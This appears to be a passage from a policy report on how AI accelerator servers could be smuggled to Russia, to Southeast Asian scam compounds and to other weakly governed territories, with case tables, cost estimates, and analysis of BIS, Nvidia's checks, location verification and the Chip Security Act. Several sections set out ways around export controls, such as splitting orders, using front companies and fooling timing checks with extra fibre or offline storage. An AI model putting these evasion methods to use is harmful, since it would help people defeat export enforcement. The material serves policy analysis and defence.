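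The Russian state did much less to obtain the servers. They came out of Dell's supply chain in Malaysia and passed through India, where Russian officials had no authority over the seller. India mattered because it had working ports, banks and customs but did not enforce American rules. When conditions tightened, Russia still had its government, its importers and its money, but by Kodik's count its supply dropped to tens of servers.

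State backing therefore helps a buyer most after someone outside the country has obtained the chips. It can also make the trade easier to detect. Shreya's customers had no reason to hide from Russian customs, and journalists in another country were able to count the 1,111 servers from the ordinary paperwork used to ship them across borders.

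## What has reached territories with weak government?

There seems to be no public report of data-centre accelerators in the militia-held borderlands of Myanmar or the special economic zones of Cambodia and Laos. It is unclear whether any have reached Libya, Somalia, Yemen, Afghanistan or the unrecognised states. But police in some of those places have counted thousands of bitcoin-mining machines, which gives some idea of how much computing hardware people can bring in.

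### Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

A special economic zone is an area where a government offers investors lighter rules and lower taxes. *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia's Special Economic Zones* (Bruno, 2026) describes how criminal groups have taken over several of them. The Golden Triangle zone in Laos has its own security forces and border controls. In Myanmar, the town of Shwe Kokko and a complex called KK Park grew up near the Thai border under the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the military government. Those in charge of these places have little reason to enforce import rules set by others.

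Their main business is online fraud, which gangs run from guarded buildings called scam compounds. Accounts of raids suggest that most of the hardware inside is phones. Soldiers took nearly 10,000 phones from Shwe Kokko in November 2025, according to The Vibes' *Myanmar expands crackdown on cross-border online scam operations* (2025). Commsrisk's *Thailand Seizes Scam Compound Equipment Headed for Cambodia* reports that Thai forces stopped a vehicle carrying another 1,251 from a Myanmar compound towards a new base in Cambodia. DVB, a Burmese news organisation, lists 871 SIM cards and dozens of smartphones among the finds at O'Smach, on the Cambodian side of the Thai border.

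Laos has plans for AI hardware. In August 2026, officials in the Boten zone, on the Chinese border, said they were preparing to build a data centre, according to Tourism Laos' *Prime Minister Calls for Tighter Oversight of Boten SEZ Amid Development Challenges* (2026). Lao News Agency's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project* describes a feasibility study for an AI zone of more than 150 hectares near the capital, Vientiane. Neither announcement is evidence that chips have arrived, but a working data centre in such a zone would make later deliveries of servers look much less odd.

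#### What the lack of reports is worth

The raids are fair evidence that the compounds they reached did not hold thousands of accelerators. The servers for a thousand accelerators weigh about 16 tonnes, and soldiers clearing a compound would find them hard to overlook. The raids are weak evidence about a few dozen accelerators, because soldiers might well write down three or four servers as "computers". They are no evidence about the compounds that nobody raided. PBS reports that work continued uninterrupted at other centres in Myanmar after the attack on KK Park.

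Outside researchers see even less. *Minimizing Risks of Criminal Exposure to Scam Compounds in Corporate Supply Chains* (Kennedy and Southern, 2026) draws on visits to compounds in Cambodia and Laos for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group in Geneva. The visitors mostly saw the buildings from outside, and sometimes went inside ones that were temporarily out of use. Reuters reporters got into an abandoned Cambodian compound called Royal Hill and found profiles of victims, scripts for love scams and a room made up as a Vietnamese bank, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026). The gang had left in a hurry, but with time to load even one van it would presumably have taken a half-million-dollar server, so what was left behind may not show whether the compound had one.

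Chip-smuggling investigators mostly focus on shipments to China rather than to territories with weak government. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site, describes Southeast Asia's enforcement problem as keeping restricted chips away from Chinese companies. An investigator who loses track of a server in Malaysia or Thailand will probably ask whether it went to China. Trade records are also less useful for weakly governed territories, because someone who takes a crate across the Moei river into Myanmar at night doesn't declare it to customs. Such records revealed Shreya's exports to Russia because a registered company declared the servers to Indian customs.

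Scam groups may also have no accelerators because they don't want any. Bruno reports that they use AI chat tools, synthetic profile photos and deepfake video, but they can get most of these from online services or run them on a few gaming cards. Myanmar's military has a more obvious use for its own hardware. Human Rights Myanmar says the military uses AI to profile people through a national biometric database, though matching faces and records probably wouldn't take thousands of accelerators.

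### How scam groups buy equipment

Most of the equipment in scam compounds comes from ordinary suppliers. According to Kennedy and Southern, the owner of a large compound typically provides tenants with the building, power, internet and security as a package. The owner's staff or an estate agent may install some equipment before the tenants arrive. The tenants buy the rest, often in bulk. They need dozens of phones for each worker because many messaging apps allow only one account per device.

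Some orders go through Chinese online shops such as Alibaba and Taobao. ZTO, a delivery company that works with them, advertises warehouses in Guangzhou and Yunnan province, from which goods travel overland through Vietnam or the Golden Triangle. The researchers found posters with ZTO's prices inside an empty compound in Kampot, Cambodia, in April 2023. Two years later they saw ZTO signs opposite the entrance to another compound, on a private road outside Vientiane. The posters and signs don't show that ZTO knew who its customers were.

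Kennedy and Southern sort suppliers by whether they know about the crime and whether they care. Some companies don't know they are serving a compound. Some know but are reluctant to stop, perhaps because the compound has powerful political allies. Others advertise for the business on Telegram. Staying ignorant is harder for a seller of accelerators than for a seller of office chairs, because the accelerator seller has a legal duty to follow up warning signs.

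Gangs periodically empty their compounds before a raid or a move, and second-hand warehouses buy what they leave behind. The owners of two warehouses in Phnom Penh said that representatives of "online" companies, a local euphemism for scam and gambling businesses, supplied them with furniture and computer hardware. The representatives seemed to be in a hurry when they called. One resale warehouse in Cambodia had a large batch of identical Thai-language keyboards. If servers ever reached the compounds in quantity, some would probably turn up in these warehouses, so they are worth watching.

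For expensive goods, the imported cars may be a better guide than the phones. Kennedy and Southern say that gangs often bring in luxury cars through contacts in government or the security services who are exempt from high import taxes. Such contacts could probably also get a crate of servers through local customs, but they would be much less help in persuading a server builder to sell it.

A buyer could purchase a server from a dealer in Shenzhen instead of the server builder and send it along the same roads as the phones. The obstacle is the price, since a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million and 1,000 chips would therefore cost up to about $425 million before transport.

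#### Front companies and money

Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, is the best-documented example of a group with the companies and cash to place a large order. *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (US Department of Justice, 2025), the indictment of its chairman, states that Prince operated dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries. US prosecutors accuse Chen of wire fraud and money laundering. A group like this could order servers through a company outside Cambodia. The United States has since imposed sanctions on Prince, but a subsidiary not named on any sanctions list could still pass a name check. No one has publicly alleged that Prince bought accelerators this way.

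In the case against Chen, the FBI seized more than 127,000 bitcoin. Fox News reports that they may have been worth more than $15 billion at the time, and later a little over $8 billion. The lower sum would buy about 116,000 B300s at the US server price, or about 19,000 at the highest price reported in China. At the price Indosat paid, 2,000 B200s would cost $87 million, about 1 per cent of that sum.

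Few other groups have probably had that much money. The FBI also seized $30 million linked to Tai Chang, a compound in militia-held Myanmar, and to other scam compounds. That would buy 54 B300 servers, or about 430 chips, at the US price, but only eight servers at the Shenzhen price. Police in Dubai raided nine compounds that were each allegedly taking in $6 million a year, enough to buy ten servers a year at the US price if the owners spent it on nothing else.

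Estimates for the whole industry are far higher. Bruno estimates $50 billion to $75 billion a year for Southeast Asia, with at least 300,000 workers, or roughly $170,000 to $250,000 per worker. The Dubai figures are similar, at nearly $200,000 for each of the 275 people arrested. Both are sums taken from victims, before the gangs pay for workers, rent, protection and money laundering. The money is also split among many separate groups. An order for thousands of current accelerators would need an owner closer to Prince's scale, or several groups willing to pool their money for a machine that none of them obviously needs.

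Compound owners who have enough money may also struggle to spend it on chips. Kennedy and Southern note that the owners often develop their own payment apps, which can switch between ordinary currencies and Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. A Shenzhen middleman might accept Tether, but Dell's distributor would expect a bank transfer from the company named on the order. US agencies are also now pursuing the gangs' funds on a large scale. *US DOJ touts "largest-ever" crackdown on scammers across the globe* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Justice Department announced in November 2026 that a worldwide operation against scammers had seized $17 billion and 14,000 devices. The $17 billion may include the Prince bitcoin.

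### Satellite terminals in Myanmar

Starlink terminals are the clearest case of modern electronics reaching these compounds in bulk against the rules. Myanmar had not licensed Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Kennedy and Southern cite reports that Thai police broke up rings smuggling receivers to compounds in the Golden Triangle in April 2024 and again in March 2025.

Counts of Starlink terminals in Myanmar's scam compounds vary greatly by source. Myanmar's military government said it had seized 30 receivers when it raided KK Park in October 2025, according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says raided scam compound, seized 30 Starlink receivers* (2025). That month SpaceX said it had cut off more than 2,500 devices used by scam compounds in Myanmar. The FBI, which gave the company location data, later said more than 7,000 terminals had been suspended.

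The KK Park raid therefore turned up about one receiver for every 80 that SpaceX disabled that month. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2,500 disabled receivers were not all in one compound. But without SpaceX's own records, the public count might have stayed in the dozens. Seizures can badly understate what a territory holds, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the lack of accelerators in raid reports.

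Starlink terminals are much easier to get than accelerators, though. One costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a rucksack. SpaceX sells them to ordinary households in many countries, so a smuggler can buy ten without being questioned about a data centre. Seven thousand terminals cost perhaps $3 million, while 7,000 B300s would cost about $480 million even at the US price.

The comparison with Starlink terminals understates how hard AI chips are to disable after delivery. A terminal is useless unless it connects to SpaceX's satellites, which lets the company find it and switch it off. An accelerator can run offline, beyond the reach of Nvidia's monitoring software, so somebody would probably have to go to the site and remove the server.

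### Bitcoin-mining machines

A bitcoin-mining machine is a box of specialised chips that repeat one kind of calculation to earn new bitcoin. It can't train or run AI models. But like AI chips, these machines are expensive by local standards and useful only in large numbers, and they have reached several badly governed places by the thousand.

Authorities in Benghazi, Libya, seized more than 1,000 bitcoin-mining machines in April 2024, according to The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025). The Libya Observer reported that the machines were earning about $45,000 a month. The Ministry of Economy had banned imports of mining equipment in 2022, but machines kept arriving. A Tripoli legal expert told The New Arab that new operations appeared faster than the authorities could dismantle them.

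The New Arab also gives an estimate of 100,000 devices for a 2023 operation in which Libyan forces arrested 50 Chinese nationals. That number is very hard to believe, because the same article puts the annual electricity use of all mining in Libya at about 0.855 terawatt-hours, an average of 98 megawatts. A machine of the kind sold in Abkhazia draws 3.5 kilowatts, so 98 megawatts would run about 28,000 of them. Even if the older models in Libya drew half as much, 100,000 would need nearly twice the estimated national total. The New Arab's *Libya says arrests 50 Chinese in crackdown on crypto mining*, apparently about the same raid, describes a video of several windowless buildings with dozens of industrial fans. Those buildings could hold thousands of machines, but 100,000 seems unlikely.

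Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia that depends on Russia, has better records. Its police inspected 1,141 addresses in 2023 and seized 3,284 mining machines, according to AbkhazWorld's *Over 600 Crypto Mining Devices Seized in Abkhazia Since Start of 2024*. Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* reports that officials identified 2,059 in 2024. Earlier in the crackdown, the government said it had seized 6,000 and that miners still had 30,000, according to Digital Money Box's *Abkhazia Seizes 6,000 Mining Devices but Fails to Disrupt Crypto Mining*.

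These totals come from many small owners. The 2023 seizures averaged fewer than three machines per address. One man in JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* bought one machine for about $1,500 and ran it on his balcony until the police came. Larger farms tend to acquire several owners on paper as soon as police discover them, which keeps each owner below the threshold for criminal charges. The head of Abkhazia's customs service doubted that new laws would help, saying, "We don't catch or prosecute murderers, so what can be said about miners?" An import ban runs until the end of 2026, but police are still finding farms. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* describes one with 49 machines in a barn.

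Iran is a functioning state, but it shows how large an illegal trade in cryptocurrency mining machines can grow. In 2021, police in Tehran seized 7,000 machines at the largest illegal site found there up to then. Asia Business Daily's *Large-scale Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation Raided in Tehran, Iran* reports that the Energy Ministry had confiscated more than 188,000 machines from some 3,330 sites, an average of 56 per site. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* reports much smaller seizures in a later year, at just over 9,000 machines.

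#### A purchase for Transnistria

One purchase looks more like what an operator seeking accelerators would have to arrange. In January 2018, Goweb International, a British Virgin Islands company run by Russian businessmen, spent $8.7 million on mining equipment for Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova. It paid through the Latvian bank ABLV. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, cites the Moldovan group Anticoruptie for these details.

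At $1,500 each, $8.7 million would buy about 5,800 machines. The buyer didn't need an internationally recognised government, because the company and the bank were both elsewhere. But the bank, ABLV, was a weak point. A month after the purchase, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit accused it of "institutionalized money laundering".

#### The "300 GPUs" in Mexico

Reports of a September 2026 raid show how easily cryptocurrency-mining hardware can be mistaken for AI chips. Mexican forces entered a suspected cartel site in Tlaola, in the mountains of Puebla, and found computers, eight satellite antennas and a transformer. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* reports 300 GPUs, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's accelerators. Aristegui Noticias' *Aseguran en Puebla inmueble con unos 300 equipos para minería de criptomonedas* (2026) instead describes about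 300 pieces of mining equipment. A photo caption in Flores's *Delincuencia pasa del huachicol a las criptomonedas en Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000.

Any GPUs in these three accounts were probably gaming cards, which some cryptocurrency miners use. None of the accounts identifies a data-centre accelerator. A future report that a militia or gang has "GPUs" will be weak evidence that it has AI chips unless the report names the model.

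#### What the machines would be worth in accelerators

The mining cases suggest that smugglers could move a similar weight of AI servers. The 1,000 machines in Benghazi, at around 14 kilograms each, weighed nearly as much as the 125 servers needed to hold 1,000 accelerators. But the mining machines were worth far less. The table prices every mining machine at the $1,500 reported in Abkhazia and every B300 at about $69,000, its share of a US server price. The results are only rough because mining machines vary a lot in price.

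| Case | Mining machines | Approximate value | B300s for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benghazi raid, 2024 | 1,000 | $1.5 million | 20 |
| Abkhazia, seizures in 2023 | 3,284 | $4.9 million | 70 |
| Goweb's purchase for Transnistria, 2018 | Perhaps 5,800 | $8.7 million | 130 |
| Tehran raid, 2021 | 7,000 | $10.5 million | 150 |
| Abkhazia, seized and remaining | 36,000 | $54 million | 790 |
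| Iran, confiscations reported in 2021 | 188,000 | $282 million | 4,100 |

Only the Iranian total is worth thousands of current accelerators, and it belonged to the owners of more than 3,000 sites. At Shenzhen prices, it would buy fewer than 700 chips.

Mining machines also have willing sellers, and no US rule comparable to the accelerator controls requires a licence to send them to Libya or Abkhazia. The bans that miners evade are local, so enforcement falls to overstretched local police and customs officers. A buyer of accelerators in Benghazi would first have to get past a server builder, a distributor and a bank in countries with effective law enforcement, and then Libyan customs.

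## How likely is a large order to be noticed or stopped?

Large orders attract attention, but often too late to keep the buyer from getting the chips. A supplier may refuse to sell, or officers may stop a shipment on its way. If somebody discovers the diversion only after delivery, the smuggler may go to prison, but the buyer may still have working hardware.

### What happened in the known cases

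Nine of the cases described so far have enough dates to compare. The Georgia case, where the order collapsed within about four months, is the only one in which the buyer seems to have received nothing.

Officers stopped shipments in at least two cases, Operation Gatekeeper and Janford, but both groups had already got hundreds of chips through. It is unclear whether officers stopped any of the 56 Keelung servers that are not known to have entered China.

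In eight of the nine cases, at least one shipment got through before anybody intervened, although the Singapore servers may have gone no further than Malaysia. This count leaves out most refusals and all undiscovered schemes, so it doesn't mean that a new order has an eight-in-nine chance of success. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25 per cent includes smuggling discovered years after delivery, so it doesn't give that chance either.

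| Case | First known delivery or sale | First known intervention | Months between | Delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2024 | Detention in Atlanta, February 2025 | 3 | Up to 480 chips |
| Shreya | April 2024 | Press report and sanctions, October 2024 | 6 | 8,000–8,900 chips |
| Super Micro insiders ($510 million of servers) | Late April 2025 | Charges, March 2026 | Up to 11 | Perhaps 10,000 chips |
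| Keelung | September 2025 at the earliest | Indictment, August 2026 | Up to 11 | About 590 chips |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Charges, November 2025 | Up to 13 | 400 chips |
| Singapore fraud case | November 2023 | Police raids, February 2025 | 15 | Servers worth up to $390 million, at least as far as Malaysia |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Charges, August 2025 | Up to 34 | Unknown |
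| Earthmade Computer | 2023 | Arrest, October 2026 | Up to 45 | Thousands of chips, if the allegations are right |

The typical gap is about a year. Investigators often know about a scheme before they charge anyone, so some of these figures overstate how long the smugglers went unnoticed. ALX, for example, had already failed a BIS check. But the table can't include schemes that are still secret, which have had longer to run.

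A delivery can take much less than a year. Shreya's shipments took about five months, and the Super Micro group allegedly needed only a few weeks. Investigators have not reported recovering chips from China or Russia in any of these cases. Discovery did cut off some of the supply, but that hurts a dealer who needs the next shipment much more than a buyer who wanted only one.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in cases like ALX and Earthmade, investigators had to reconstruct events from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips provided no information about their location.

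### What draws attention as an order grows

In one of the large deals that reporters found, an order for 2,400 chips worth $120 million prompted Nvidia to make a site visit. That many chips fill 300 servers, and a company ordering that many should have a data centre to show. An order for three or four servers would look normal from a university or a bank, and a supplier has much less reason to send someone to inspect them.

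In another case, Nvidia's staff found that the supposed end user in Thailand had never heard of the order. Asking the named customer is one of the easiest checks, and it exposes anyone who uses a real company's name without permission. It doesn't help if the named company is part of the scheme, as Company-1 allegedly was in the Super Micro case.

The size of their orders alone did not stop the two largest buyers. One of them, Megaspeed, showed many warning signs early on. Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an interview with the think tank's China specialist Chris McGuire, repeats several that the New York Times reported. In November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. This was about three weeks after the US had tightened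 its rules on Chinese-owned firms abroad. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $33 million in assets, and its later imports were worth about 140 times that.

A large order therefore makes a supplier ask questions, but whether the sale goes through depends on who seems to be buying. As far as anyone knows, the Georgia buyers had neither Megaspeed's backers nor Company-1's insiders, and their order failed even though it was a small fraction of the size of either company's.

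### Do smaller orders avoid notice?

Splitting a purchase makes each order less conspicuous, but it gives investigators more chances to find one. Suppose a buyer divides a lot into ten consignments, each with a 10 per cent chance of seizure. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten arrive is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

On average, nine of the ten consignments still arrive. A single consignment with the same risk would arrive 90 per cent of the time and otherwise be a total loss. Splitting the order therefore protects the buyer against losing everything, but makes it likely that officers will intercept at least one consignment.

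The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and the risks aren't independent. Shipments for one buyer tend to share people, bank accounts and paperwork, so one seizure can expose the others. The Gatekeeper and Janford groups each lost more than one shipment after getting their first chips through.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers be required to report any customer whose orders total more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months. This would catch a buyer who places many small orders with one company. Orders spread across several sellers would show up only if BIS combined their reports.

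### How much can BIS investigate?

BIS has only several hundred employees to cover all the civilian goods that also have military uses. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Company-1 alone spent more than five times that on servers. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the full $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, and they also blame its outdated technology. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible with BIS's resources, because investigators have to follow goods through many companies and countries.

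The agency and its partners can still watch a few shipments closely. In August 2025, OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relayed a report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used them only for shipments already under investigation. A tracker can show a diversion as it happens, which gives officers a chance to act before delivery, but only if someone already suspects the shipment.

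Insiders told CBS News that Commerce Department leaders had impeded investigations, and one said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises a New York Times account of one inquiry. Unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". If the insiders are right, more staff alone would not have sped up the inquiries.

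### Nvidia's record and its new controls

BIS can't inspect every customer, so Nvidia and the server builders do much of the checking. US officials had already criticised Nvidia's checks, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked who had overseen the company's export controls. Nvidia had until the 25th to answer, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia has until November 25 to explain suspicions about chips* (2026).

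The criticism was harsher at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, told Jensen Huang she didn't know whether the problem was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence", NPR reports. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

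*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, despite his admission about smuggling, maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said that Nvidia couldn't control how its chips moved through the supply chain. That defence is fair when a reseller's customer sells to someone Nvidia has never heard of, but it is weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia had certified itself.

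Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also told the senators that he learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to it until June 2025, at least five months later. An investigation isn't proof, and Nvidia may have had reasons to wait, but a cautious seller could have paused deliveries while it asked about the investigation.

Huang said in his written statement he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That wording leaves open whether Nvidia should have been more suspicious. McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure at the very least, but leaves it to investigators to decide whether Nvidia knew of any diversion.

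Besides a chief compliance officer, Nvidia has created the post of vice-president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia made these changes after cutting its list of approved buyers in Asia, and it is too early to know whether the changes will stop more orders. A buyer who tries to order thousands of chips at the end of 2026 will probably face harder questions than Megaspeed did in 2023.

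The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to China's military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). That is nearly twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China. Customer screening would not have flagged the approved sales as illegal.

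### Measuring where a chip is

A different approach is to check the chips after delivery. Delay-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A machine nearer the server can't answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key.

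Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = response time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a company says that its servers are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. A chip there replies in 5 milliseconds:

5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is therefore within 500 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen or Mogadishu, because a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and at least 65 from Mogadishu, about 6,500 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could have travelled only 750 kilometres and back in 5 milliseconds.

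A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The chip may have moved, or the network may only be busy. Testing from more servers can help show which. If the same chip answers a server in Hong Kong within 1 millisecond, it is within 100 kilometres of Hong Kong, so it cannot be in Malaysia.

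*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using such information to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. Someone has since built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper annual figure is less than the price of four B300 servers in Shenzhen.

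*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It finds that timing checks backed by physical inspections are the best available way to verify location, and that they would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also proposes that an independent organisation run the servers, because a chip designer has an incentive not to find its own products in the wrong country.

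#### Which chips would it miss?

The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected. It can't locate a server in a crate or a warehouse, so it would usually detect a diversion after delivery rather than prevent one, and it would miss a machine that its owner keeps offline. If the rules required regular replies, a missing reply would be suspicious, but an owner could say that the machines were in storage, as Company-1 allegedly did.

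Older chips are another gap, because Nvidia's system will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Manufacturers could add the function to some earlier models with a software update, but someone who has smuggled H100s has no reason to install it.

An owner might also try to deceive the servers. Genuine replies vary in speed, so the server must allow extra time, and each extra millisecond lets the owner hide about 100 kilometres of fibre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries to reduce this problem. Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

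Nvidia's existing monitoring software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that customers can disable or remove it. It may help an honest cloud company that wants to prove where its machines are, but a smuggler would leave it off.

Even if a landmark server accurately traced 1,000 chips to a militia's compound in a poorly governed territory, there might be no police force able or willing to seize them. But investigators could look up which company had signed for the chips and stop it from buying more, so regular location checks would threaten the intermediaries more than the operator.

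### A chip that needs permission to run

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a much stricter system, called 5G CATS, that would put a 5G radio inside the chip's package. Each approved data centre would have its own mobile-phone cell, run by a licensed operator rather than the chip's owner. The chip would regularly answer a timed challenge through that cell. A correct, prompt answer would give it a "lease", permission to compute for a short period. If the lease ran out, the chip would stop until it passed another check.

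Reply times over ordinary 5G vary too much for this check. In the simulations, the acceptance limit was about 39 milliseconds above the fastest honest reply, enough to hide almost 4,000 kilometres of fibre. A faster type of 5G cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds. The system then rejected 27 per cent of replies that came through 150 kilometres of extra fibre, 99 per cent at 250 kilometres and all of them at 300 kilometres or more.

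The lease would solve the offline problem, because a chip that lost contact would soon stop working. But the results so far come only from simulations of one chip in an otherwise empty cell, and a real data centre might have thousands of chips. The radio also has to be part of the chip's package, so the system would not cover accelerators already on the market.

### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that regulators could introduce within about a year. They rate customer checks as medium, document checks as low and physical inspections as high. The other methods that check buyers or chips from a distance get these ratings:

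| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch a data centre remotely | Medium | The owner could substitute fake video |
| Video tour | An inspector tells staff where to point the camera | Medium | The owner could still stage the scene |
| Random returns | The owner must send in particular chips within a day or two | High | Needs a register of owners and secure places to receive chips |
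| Delay-based checks | Landmark servers time the chip's replies | High | Can't see chips in transit, in storage or offline |
| Audits of customer checks | An outside auditor reviews the seller's work | Medium | Sellers may fail to report customers |
| Audits of cloud use | An auditor reviews how much computing each customer gets | Medium | Customers can spread their work across providers |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results. A "high" rating means a method would be hard to evade, even for a well-funded group with state links.

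Random returns would be especially good at exposing large diversions. Suppose Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips, about 37 per cent of its imports, really were missing, and BIS asked for ten chips at random. The chance that at least one would be among the missing is:

1 − 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

If only 5 per cent were missing, the chance would be about 40 per cent. Returning a few chips would not be a great burden, since data centres already replace faulty ones. One American research centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But BIS would have to know who owned each chip, and it has no register of owners.

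Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods, with timing checks to find suspicious chips and visits to follow up. They note that nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on particular facilities. A chip inspector who visits only the data centre on the export papers could similarly miss chips held elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

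The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory by requiring exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in July its supporters moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

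The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its work on location software also suggests that tracking is feasible.

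The bill doesn't require timing checks, so the Commerce Department could accept inspections or a company's own statements instead. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says this flexibility is meant to include secure data centres with no outside connection, but it could also let weak methods through. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls inspections "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give owners time to move things. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, because the Super Micro group allegedly had enough time to relabel replicas before an inspection.

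By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Scott endorsed the chip measures on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

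If the bill becomes law in December, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. The version the House committee passed covers later resales abroad as well as new exports. An operator who already had the chips and never sold them would have no transaction to declare.

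## What would it take to assemble thousands of chips in such a territory?

A buyer in a poorly governed territory would have to raise the money, present a company that suppliers find credible, find a willing seller, get the servers across the final border and then keep them. How hard each step is depends on the size of the lot and who is buying. The estimate below uses lots of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 B300s. It covers only purchase and delivery, not whether anyone could power, connect and maintain the machines.

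### The cost of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 chips

| | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 13 | 125 | 625 |
| Cost at the US price ($550,000 a server) | $7 million | $69 million | $344 million |
| Cost at the mid-2025 Chinese price for B200s ($420,000–$490,000) | $5–6 million | $52–61 million | $262–306 million |
| Cost at the late-2026 Chinese price for B300s ($3–3.4 million) | $39–44 million | $375–425 million | $1.9–2.1 billion |
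| Typical dealer orders (200–300 chips) | Less than one | 4 or 5 | 17–25 |
| H100-equivalents | 250 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Share of the world's stock | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.025% |

The top of the late-2026 range comes from Ferreira, and the bottom from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The figures exclude freight, bribes, network equipment and lost shipments. An operator who expected to lose a tenth of the servers in transit would have to order 139 to receive 125.

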